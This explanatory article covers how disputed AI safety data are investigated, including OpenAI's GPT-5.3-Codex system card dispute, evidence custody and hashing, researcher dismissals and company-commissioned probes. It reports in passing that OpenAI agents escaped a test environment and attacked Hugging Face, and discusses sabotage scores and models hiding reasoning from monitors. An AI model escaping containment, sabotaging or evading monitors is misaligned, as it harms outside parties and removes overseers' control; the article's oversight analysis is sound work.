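# Independent investigation of disputed safety data at AI developers

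## What a dispute over AI safety data is

The companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems also produce most of the evidence on whether those systems are safe. This safety data consists of the evaluation results, incident records and usage figures that a developer relies on to say how safe a system is. Employees, outside researchers and public officials sometimes accuse a developer of misreporting its safety data or disclosing only the favorable part. An investigation of such an accusation is independent if the investigators would gain no more from one finding than from another, whether in money, employment, reputation or future access to the company's systems.

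### Where the data come from

Developers usually publish safety data in a system card, a report released with a model that describes its tests, results and safeguards (Google calls its version a model card). A companion document, the safety framework, sets out the developer's rules on which risk levels call for which safeguards. Developers apply these rules to the results in the card, so a dispute about one document tends to involve the other.

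OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) is a typical example of published safety data. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published it on 5 February 2026 with a model that writes and runs software. The card covers how the model handles forbidden requests, the isolated environment ("sandbox") it works in, and its abilities in biology, cybersecurity and AI research. In one test, the Cyber Range, the model had to carry out 15 attack scenarios in emulated computer networks. OpenAI gave it 16 attempts at each and counted a pass if at least one succeeded. The model passed 12 scenarios, or 80%, compared with 53% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. A high score on this kind of test is a cause for concern. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the "High" level of cyber capability in its framework, but that it could not rule this out, so it treated the model as High.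 This was the first launch it had treated as High in cybersecurity.

OpenAI's staff ran most of these tests. Two outside firms, the security company Irregular and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, examined near-final versions, and OpenAI summarised their findings in the card. OpenAI also judges the results itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, names the same group and committee. Cards have grown a good deal in the meantime, though the developer still compiles them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, has more than 25 pages on how well a monitor can follow what the model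 is doing, and includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, object to this arrangement. They argue that the same companies evaluate their systems, decide which failures matter and determine what the public hears. Their article advocates for a bill in the US Congress, and it overstates one point when it says the public knows of that summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. In the best known of these, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's own security team noticed the intrusion. The objection seems accurate for test results that a developer leaves out of a card, because these have no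 victim who may speak up, as a cyberattack does.

### Four kinds of dispute

The simplest charge is that a figure is false. OpenAI gives GPT-5.3-Codex a score of 90% on CVE-Bench, a public set of tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in web applications. If the success rate in the logs of those runs were 70%, the published score would be wrong regardless of the test's quality, and anyone with the logs could check it by counting. A statement can be false in the same way. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experimental tests while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Records of who was watching, and when, would confirm or refute that allegation.

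A developer can also publish a true figure and withhold others. Every system card leaves things out, so this is selective reporting only if the omission changes the conclusion a reader would draw. OpenAI states that it displays only "a subset" of its tests on forbidden content, and that its account of the cyber safeguards summarises a fuller internal report whose details might help attackers. It also ran only 34 of the 40 CVE-Bench tasks, because it had trouble moving the rest onto its own infrastructure. The reported score was 90%. Including the other six tasks would have lowered it to about 76.5% if the model had failed them all, or raised it to about 91.5% if it had solved them all. Readers can calculate this range only because OpenAI disclosed the gap. When a developer doesn't disclose an omission, checking the published numbers won't reveal it, so an investigator needs the full list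 of tests that the company ran.

A description of safety data can mislead even when every relevant number is published. One of the biology tests in the card is a quiz on practical laboratory knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. An earlier model, GPT-5.2-Thinking, appears to do worse on it than neighbouring models, but it refused or gave a deliberately safe answer 30% of the time. OpenAI explains this, and adds that it counts refusals as successes when it decides internally whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Without the explanation, readers would mistake refusals for a lack of knowledge. There is a smaller example in the Cyber Range table. GPT-5.2-Thinking's combined pass rate of 47% is 7 passes out of 15 scenarios, but four of the 15 have a dash instead of a result. Over the 11 scenarios with results, its rate is 64%, compared with 91% for GPT-5.3-Codex.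 The newer model is well ahead either way, and OpenAI attaches a footnote to the 47%, but the headline comparison shifts depending on whether the four scenarios are included, even though the underlying records are the same.

Finally, the parties may agree on the data but disagree on how the safety framework applies to them, which logs cannot settle. An investigator has to read the rules, find out how the company understood them before anyone complained, and then decide whether the agreed facts trigger them. The best documented example concerns the same system card.

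### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Within days of the model's release, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity. At that level, the framework requires special safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model itself acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before deployment. The accusation had legal weight because SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

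OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the wording, which OpenAI conceded was "ambiguous". It interprets the rule as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to complete a long attack without human direction. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, and that OpenAI had clarified the rule's intent in the system card.

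The disputed words are in a table with separate columns for the capability, the associated risk and the safeguards. In the row for High cyber capability, the phrase about autonomy is in the risk column, where it introduces one of two dangers, that a model able to get around OpenAI's internal controls could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. A literal reading therefore favours the Midas Project. OpenAI's reading is not absurd, because each safeguard is presumably meant to address a danger, and the misalignment safeguards address the one that carries the autonomy condition. Another table in the framework, on risks that OpenAI is still researching, also gives its reading some support. The "potential response" to long-range autonomy in that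 table is to require a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is also High in some category, which would be odd if a High rating were always enough.

Both readings leave open how widely OpenAI's employees were using the model, and from what date. The safeguards column refers to large-scale *internal* deployment, meaning use by OpenAI's own staff, while the dispute was about a public release. Neither side's argument, as Nolan reports it, addresses this question, and the answer would have to come from company records.

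If OpenAI's reading is right, the dispute depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy, which the company admits it has no definitive way to measure. It relied on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The system card contains evidence for both sides. In it, OpenAI writes that the Cyber Range results suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy", but the model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of planning and executing multi-stage attacks. Apollo found the model markedly better at sabotage than its predecessors (0.88 on a scale to 1.00, against 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex). It warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on inability, and OpenAI's defence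 was an argument of this kind.

The timing also counts somewhat against OpenAI, because it published its clarification with the release that the clarification excused. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt beforehand. A memo from 2025 with the same interpretation would be much better evidence of good faith, but only someone with access to OpenAI's files could say whether one exists.

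No finding on the February charge appears to have come out by late November 2026, and the California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project has since made further accusations. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a May 2026 framework in which OpenAI promises to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project says OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 (first as a preview) and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI again said that it was "confident" in its compliance. The attorney general sued OpenAI in November, as the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) recounts, but that case arose from the July attack and does not settle the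 charge about GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Late and missing reports

Some complaints concern data that nobody outside the company has seen. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reports that 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter in August 2025, which the campaign group PauseAI published. Google had promised at an international summit in 2024 to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, then published a six-page card three weeks later and a longer report in late June. The lawmakers called the delay a "failure to honour" the promise. They also complained that the six-page card had no substantive detail on outside testing and that Google would not confirm whether government bodies had taken part in it.

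Google answered that it was keeping its commitments and that AISI and other third parties had tested Gemini 2.5. This supplied the missing confirmation but not the test results. The rest of the dispute was partly about the meaning of "deployment". Google had called the March version a "preview" and tied its detailed report to the final version, whereas the lawmakers wanted deployment to mean the moment the public can use a model. Nobody needed Google's records to establish the dates, and the records would not have shown which definition the promise implied.

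A much larger count shows most clearly the limits of what an outsider can infer when a developer publishes nothing. In October 2026 Reuters reported that SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, had reviewed 857 model releases by nine Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek. Baptista gives the totals in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*, a French version of the Reuters story. The firm found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model for 31 releases (3.6%), and for nine (1.1%) the result was available by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813.

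SemiAnalysis's method lowers the percentage. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), it required a quantitative result or a substantive conclusion, ignored general statements that a company had trained or tested for safety, and did not extend a result for a main model to its other sizes and versions. A developer that tests one flagship model thoroughly and releases it in ten sizes would score one in ten. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by these shares because the companies name and count versions differently. It also gave no comparable figure for American developers, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, so the count cannot show that Chinese firms disclose less than American ones.

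The lack of a published result does not prove that a test was never run, as SemiAnalysis also pointed out. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* provides direct evidence of this. It describes tests by CAICT, a Chinese research institute that in July 2025 released evaluations covering 15 models from three companies. CAICT has found high risks in some Chinese models, but it anonymises most of its results, so readers usually cannot tie them to a named system. The SemiAnalysis figure measures what an outsider can check. Proving that a particular developer skipped a particular test requires internal records.

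### Investigations and their neighbours

Investigators of a specific charge start with a disputed statement and ask whether it was true, complete and fair, whereas routine evaluators start with a model. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, by trying to hijack it with the best of 31 publicly known attacks and recording how often the hijacked model carried out a malicious task. CAISI also noted that Z.ai had reported no agent security results of its own. This kind of evaluation can reveal a discrepancy but not how it arose. A developer may misreport tests of a safe model or publish an honest system card for a dangerous one.

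An audit checks a company's statements or practices against a standard, usually on a schedule and without any accusation. Freedman and Hadfield have audits in mind when they compare AI developers with public companies, which cannot certify their own accounts. An auditor checks only a sample of records and may never open the file a whistleblower is talking about. An accident inquiry starts from an event and works back to its causes, so it examines what went wrong rather than what the company told people. A case can involve both. In its suit over the Hugging Face attack, California asks how the agents got out and whether OpenAI's earlier assurances were deceptive.

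Several sorts of people can take on a disputed charge:

- A company's board can appoint a law firm or a panel of outsiders and give it access to staff and files.
- Independent technical researchers can examine records by agreement with the developer, as METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, did after the Hugging Face attack.
- A regulator or public prosecutor can demand documents, as in California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), which announced such a demand to OpenAI.
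- A court can order the parties to a lawsuit to hand over evidence and then rule on it.
- A legislature can call witnesses and request papers through a committee.
- A government testing body such as AISI or CAISI can repeat a disputed test if it can get the same version of the model.
- A university or learned society can convene scientists who know the methods, though it usually has no power to compel anyone outside its own ranks.
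- Journalists and watchdogs such as the Midas Project can compare public documents and interview insiders, with no right to see anything else.
- Licensed verification organisations, which the bill that Freedman and Hadfield support would create, could one day judge whether a developer's framework really contains the risks.

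## From allegation to secured evidence

Whoever handles a disputed allegation must decide early whether it deserves a full investigation, and must secure the records before anyone can alter them. Biomedical research in the US has a detailed procedure for both tasks, currently set out in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) regulation *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024; 42 CFR Part 93). The regulation applies to universities, hospitals and companies that seek or receive research money from the department's Public Health Service. They must comply with the current version from 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024). The regulation would not normally cover an AI developer's system cards, but it is a useful model because it deals with organisations that have to investigate results their own people produced.

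### Assessment, inquiry and investigation

When an allegation arrives, a designated official, usually the institution's Research Integrity Officer, assesses it against three criteria in *Subpart C—Responsibilities of Institutions* of the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The allegation must describe research misconduct (fabrication, falsification or plagiarism), concern research that the regulation covers, and be "sufficiently credible and specific so that potential evidence of research misconduct may be identified".

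To meet the last criterion, an allegation must be detailed enough for the official to know where to look, but the accuser doesn't have to prove it. The Midas Project's charge about GPT-5.3-Codex would qualify because the group named the model, the rule in OpenAI's framework and the point at which OpenAI should have complied, and the relevant company records are easy to identify. (The charge might still not count as misconduct, because it is a disagreement over what a rule means.) A complaint that a company "cuts corners on safety" would not meet the criterion until someone tied it to a particular test or document.

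If the allegation meets all three criteria, the institution must open an inquiry. If it doesn't, the official must record why, in enough detail for the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), the HHS office that oversees these cases, to review the refusal later. The official must act "promptly", but the regulation sets no number of days, so complaints are easiest to delay at this stage. HHS had proposed moving cases to an inquiry automatically after 30 days without a decision, but it dropped this from the final rule, according to the newsletter Report on Research Compliance (2024).

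An inquiry is a preliminary look at the evidence to decide whether the allegation "may have substance". The institution has 90 days, and must explain in its report if it takes longer. It notifies the accused person (the "respondent" in the regulation) in writing before or as the inquiry begins, and lets them comment on the report. Nobody can make a finding of misconduct at this stage. An institution can probably still end a case here by deciding that it was an honest error or a difference of opinion, because HHS also dropped a proposal to forbid that. Institutions would often do this in AI disputes. OpenAI's answer to the Midas Project, for example, amounts to claiming a difference of opinion.

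A full investigation must begin within 30 days of the decision to hold one. The investigators examine all relevant records and interview the respondent, the complainant and anyone else who appears to have relevant information, recording and transcribing each interview. They must also follow up signs of further misconduct. The institution has 180 days to finish, including 30 for the respondent to comment on a draft report, and needs ORI's agreement to take longer. If it plans to drop the case because the respondent has confessed or settled, it must notify ORI first.

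Together, these limits allow 300 days after the assessment before anyone has to justify a delay. OpenAI published the system cards for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra about seven months apart, so an investigation at this pace could easily end after the company had replaced the model in question. A developer could agree to shorter limits, but they would not restore a deleted model version.

The duty to give reasons for a refusal may be the part most worth copying. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to OpenAI on 29 October. According to the letter, two employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The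 lawmakers took this from *The New York Times*, so it is a third-hand account. If OpenAI had kept a written record of the warning and its reasons for setting it aside, investigators could now check it. One gap in Part 93 is that the institution need not tell complainants whether it will investigate, so it can fully document a refusal without the person who raised the matter ever hearing of it.

The procedure also needs one large change to suit an AI developer. Part 93 assumes that the accused is a researcher and that the institution can judge the case fairly, with ORI checking its work. In a dispute over a system card, the accused may be the company itself or the leaders who approved the card. An official who reports to those leaders would struggle to judge the charge impartially. Someone outside the company would have to judge it, and someone would also have to do ORI's job, which includes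 requesting further evidence, sending back deficient work and making its own findings.

### What to freeze

Sequestering records means taking them out of the control of the people whose work is in question. Part 93 requires institutions to do this promptly, inventory the records, and, whenever possible, obtain them before or when they notify the respondent. This timing is partly due to a rule about missing evidence in eCFR's *Subpart A—General*. If respondents knowingly destroy relevant records after learning of the allegation, the destruction is evidence of misconduct, and so is refusing to hand over records they claim to have. The rule does not cover records that disappeared earlier, and it is hard to apply when nobody can show what existed.

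Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Research Records* (2025) explains what good custody looks like. A reviewer should be able to trace a published result back to its source data. That requires the raw files with their metadata (such as when someone created or changed them), because a screenshot loses this information. It also requires an audit trail from the start of the study to its end, and a log of who has been responsible for the evidence and where they kept it. ORI had laboratories in mind, but the same reasoning gives a list for an AI developer:

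- The exact model version, with its weights (the numbers that training produced) and any safety filters that ran alongside it. A developer may update a model without changing its name, and a re-run on the newer version cannot confirm or refute the old score. An investigator of the GPT-5.3-Codex card would also need the near-final versions that the outside testers used.
- The test code, meaning the tasks, the software that connects the model to its tools, and the program that scores the answers. If someone loosens what the scoring program accepts, the score rises although the model is the same.
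- The prompts and settings, including how many attempts the model had. Where one success in 16 attempts is enough, as in OpenAI's Cyber Range, a model that succeeds 10% of the time on a single try will pass about 81% of the time if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.9¹⁶).
- A list of all runs, including the ones that crashed or that the team abandoned. This is the main protection against selective reporting. The best source is the system that allots computing time, which logs each job automatically, since a team's own notes may leave out the same runs as the card.
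- The raw transcripts, with everything the model wrote and every command it issued. A refusal and a failed attempt can both score zero, as in OpenAI's biology quiz, and only the transcript tells them apart.
- The grader outputs. Another model or a person often marks the answers, so investigators need each verdict along with the grader's instructions, and its version if it was a model. They can then mark a sample again.
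- The drafts of the system card and the messages about them, which may show who took out a result, when, and for what stated reason. An old memo on how the company read its own framework would turn up here too.

Someone also has to switch off routine deletion on the first day. Chat systems can erase old messages on a schedule, and engineers delete old model files to save storage, so evidence can be lost even if no one means to hide it.

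Investigators cannot remove a computing cluster that hundreds of people are using. Part 93 sensibly lets investigators accept copies when laboratory instruments are shared, if the copies are "substantially equivalent in evidentiary value" to the originals. A redacted copy would rarely meet that test. In its lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, California alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested the allegation, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general.

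The American model is too weak for this purpose in one respect. The institution must compile a single index of its evidence, but Office of Research Integrity (2025) notes an exception for records that the institution "did not consider or rely on", though it must still keep them for seven years. When the charge is selective reporting, a run that nobody considered may be the only evidence, and a reader of the index would not know it existed. An inventory at an AI developer should therefore list everything that the custodian froze, whether or not anyone read it.

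### What a hash can and cannot prove

A developer will be reluctant to let model weights leave its own machines, since anyone who stole them could run the model. An outsider can still detect later changes to the weights by keeping a cryptographic hash of them, a short code that a standard formula computes from a file. One common formula, SHA-256, produces a 64-character code for a file of any size. The same file always produces the same code, but changing a single letter produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code.

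On the day of the freeze, a technician computes the hash of every file on the inventory and lists the results. A custodian outside the team, such as a law firm or regulator, watches and takes away a dated copy of the list. Months later, investigators compute the hashes again. If a file's hash matches the custodian's copy, the file hasn't changed since the freeze. A mismatch shows that the file has changed, but not what changed or who did it. The custodian has to be an outsider because a team that held both the files and the list could edit a transcript, compute a new hash and replace the old one.

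These steps protect the records only from the freeze onwards. If an employee edits a transcript on Monday and the technician hashes it on Tuesday, the false version will pass every later check. A hash also can't reveal that a file never reached the inventory, or that a scoring program was wrong from the start. Investigators therefore need records that other people or machines made at the time, such as computing bills, backups and the copies that outside testers kept. If the job log lists 50 runs of a test and the inventory has 40, the company has to explain the missing ten. A developer that wanted more credibility could hash each run automatically as it finished and send the hash to the custodian the same day, before any dispute began. This would leave very little time to falsify a result.

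A language model's answers usually vary between runs, so repeating a test will produce new transcripts with hashes that do not match the original ones, and this mismatch is not a sign of tampering.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Frozen records are of limited use unless somebody raises the charge and tells investigators where to look, and that person is often an employee. Part 93 requires institutions to take reasonable steps to protect good-faith complainants from retaliation. It also requires them to keep anyone with an unresolved conflict of interest from handling the case. OpenAI's own channel did not meet the second standard when Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* examined it in December 2025, because reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. OpenAI was then the only major AI company with a public whistleblowing policy. It had not committed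 to publishing how many reports it received or what became of them, so outsiders couldn't tell a channel that nobody needed from one that nobody trusted. (State law adds some protection for whistleblowers.)

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The House Democrats use the term "apparent whistleblowers" loosely for them, since in the published accounts they do not accuse OpenAI of falsifying safety data. The three had argued inside the company against designs that would hide more of a model's reasoning from human monitors. Korbak and Balesni had also worked on the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the main technical contact for the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research.

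Much of the sequence is undisputed. The fullest account is a *Wall Street Journal* article, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the researchers had set the messaging app Signal to automatically delete their chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood, and METR had contracted him to help analyse the logs of the attack. OpenAI dismissed all three researchers on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

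OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss them for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a company statement that refers to a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. The company has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled.

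The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it. The three said in a joint letter to OpenAI that they were not the source of the leak and had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Greenblatt also denies leaking to The Information.

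Wang's case is the most puzzling. She says OpenAI told her the reason was repeated access to an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, and had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman then said the company had no problem with the access itself, so its actual objection is unexplained.

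Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a rule about messaging apps while doing authorised work, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against its critics. OpenAI's wish to keep employment matters private is a fair reason for not publishing its evidence, but a weaker reason for giving the researchers nothing in writing. If that happened, they received less than a respondent under Part 93, who is entitled to written notice of the allegation. The newsletter thezvi pointed out that OpenAI did not say whether it had told the three about the additional breach. None of this establishes retaliation. The House Democrats asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. Specific answers would do more to settle the matter than either side's statements so far.

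The disappearing messages make it harder to find out whether an employee leaked something, because a deleted chat can't be used to prove a leak or to clear the employee. Korbak calls them a "basic security best practice", and he has a point about protecting secrets from thieves. But people who work with outside investigators would be safer on a channel that keeps every message, with a copy held by someone other than their employer.

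The underlying conflict is hard to avoid because an outside investigator needs frank conversations with the staff who know the systems, and the company's confidentiality rules cover many of the same facts. Employees have to judge what they may share, message by message, and the company can later decide that they judged wrongly. A similar dispute arose at OpenAI in April 2024, when the company dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. He has a stake in the dispute, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI's account is correct, because staff still don't know which act led to the three dismissals.

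In their letter the researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic, a rival developer, has announced such a rule, telling staff that they should share information with METR except in certain categories, including "model architectures", the internal designs of its models. With a written rule, employees have much less guesswork to do. But this one would not have helped with Balesni and Korbak's main worry, that new architectures would make models harder to monitor, because staff who saw that happening could not give METR the details.

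## Investigations commissioned by the company

Most companies facing a serious accusation first investigate it themselves, some with their own staff. In the statement that Financial Express reproduced, OpenAI attributed its dismissal of the three safety researchers to an "internal investigation" but did not say who had carried it out. When the accusation concerns senior managers, the board of directors often hires an outside law firm.

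### The special committee and legal privilege

Usually, the board forms a special committee of directors who had no part in the disputed events. The committee hires a law firm and agrees with it on the questions to answer. The lawyers collect emails, chat messages and files, search them for relevant passages, and interview employees about what they find. They brief the committee as they go, sometimes only orally. The committee then recommends action to the full board, which decides whether to publish a report, a summary or nothing.

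Two rules of American law keep much of this work secret. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications in which a client seeks or receives legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material that lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit, such as interview notes and draft reports. Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* that this secrecy is a large part of the appeal for them, and that publishing the findings is generally not in a company's interest.

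Neither rule protects the company's ordinary records from disclosure. The log of a safety test is still a business record after a lawyer has read it, and a court can order the company to produce it. But the company can usually keep secret what the engineer who ran the test told the lawyer. The privilege belongs to the company rather than the engineer, so only the company can waive it.

Investigations commissioned by a company can turn out very differently, as three examples show. Cruise, a driverless-car developer mostly owned by General Motors (GM), hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what it had told regulators about a crash, and filed the resulting report with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). OpenAI hired WilmerHale to review the removal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, and published a summary. The drug company Merck hired a former judge to examine how its managers had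 handled Vioxx, a painkiller. Much of what is known about his methods comes from a court order, *In re Vioxx Products Liability Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2007).

| | Cruise | OpenAI | Merck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Cruise and GM | Special committee of the board | Special committee of six outside directors |
| Investigators | Quinn Emanuel | WilmerHale | John Martin of Debevoise & Plimpton, with 14 lawyers and six legal assistants |
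| Duration | Three months, to January 2024 | Three months, to March 2024 | 20 months, to July 2006 |
| Evidence | Over 205,000 documents; 88 interviewees | Over 30,000 documents; dozens of interviews | Access to millions of pages and to current and former staff |
| Main question | What did Cruise tell officials about the crash? | Why did the board remove Altman? | Did senior managers knowingly endanger patients? |
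| Published | A 105-page report and a redacted engineering study | A summary of a few paragraphs | Over 1,700 pages, including appendices |

### Cruise and Quinn Emanuel

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later explained that the car had tried to pull over because its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. Cruise employees briefed several government bodies the next day. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel the following day.

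The case resembles a dispute over a system card, because the charge was that a developer had given an incomplete account of its own safety record. With unlimited access to staff and files, Quinn Emanuel could reconstruct much of the night minute by minute. An engineer reported the dragging in a company chat channel at 3:45 a.m., and a link to the full 45-second video appeared there at 6:28 a.m. Over 100 employees, including some who gave the briefings, had received this information beforehand. Yet nobody mentioned the dragging at the first meetings with the DMV and the federal car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The staff had planned to play the video and wait for questions. At the NHTSA meeting the connection was poor, and the engineer playing the video paused it at the moment of impact and never restarted it.

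Cruise's written reports are harder to excuse. NHTSA required a description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise had a paralegal write the first report. He said he did not know about the dragging, and the company lawyers who saw his draft did not add it. A week later he filed a second report that said there were no updates. Cruise disclosed the dragging only in its third report, in November, after GM urged it to.

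Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them.

This conclusion rests on weaker evidence than the timeline does. Quinn Emanuel interviewed no regulators, so it heard only one side of the meetings. That was a serious gap for the DMV meeting, because a forensic review could not determine which video Cruise had shown there, and the officials who attended might have remembered. Cruise also laid off much of its workforce on 14 December, seven weeks into the investigation, and some former workers then declined interviews or didn't reply. They included two remote operators who, according to a colleague's notes, had seen parts of the collision as it happened. Quinn Emanuel did not consider the missing interviews essential.

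Another problem is that GM, Cruise's majority owner, was also a client. Smith (2024) pointed out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Quinn's report contains nothing on GM's internal discussions and almost nothing on its dealings with Cruise. The chapter on the NHTSA reports presents GM mainly as the party that pressed for a fuller account. That portrayal may be fair, but readers can't check it without GM's records.

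NHTSA announced a settlement with Cruise over several incomplete crash reports, including the first two on this collision. Cruise had to pay $1.5 million under NHTSA's order, and it amended four reports. In November 2024 it also settled a criminal case, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Prosecutors agreed to hold off on the charge for three years if Cruise met certain conditions.

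The prosecutors' account of the video and the written reports closely matches Quinn Emanuel's, so the law firm seems to have got the main facts right. But less than ten months after the firm reported that it had not established an intent to mislead, Cruise accepted a charge that requires a form of that intent. The admission doesn't prove that any particular executive lied, because "influence" is a broad word and companies often settle to avoid a trial. It is still a good reason to trust this kind of investigation more on what happened than on what people intended.

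### OpenAI and WilmerHale

OpenAI's board removed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid". It agreed to rehire him four days later, after employees threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. The departing directors demanded an independent inquiry into his conduct, according to Mint's *Why was Sam Altman fired by OpenAI in 2023?*, which summarises a 2026 investigation by *The New Yorker*. Altman was running the company again by the time the committee hired WilmerHale on 8 December, so a damning finding would have meant reversing the recent decision to rehire him.

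WilmerHale reviewed the events around the removal, along with management and governance issues that had come to the old board's attention or that the firm identified itself. This scope could have included misleading statements about safety, but OpenAI did not announce the review as a test of its safety data, and the published summary contains no assessment of any evaluation or safety procedure.

The central finding was that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down. According to OpenAI's summary, the board acted within its discretion, and Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This clears Altman only weakly, because conduct can justify dismissing a chief executive without requiring it. WilmerHale also concluded that the board's public statement had "accurately recounted" its decision and reasons. That confirms what the directors believed about Altman's candour, but not that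 they were right. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, noted on the day of the announcement that the summary did not explain what had caused the loss of trust.

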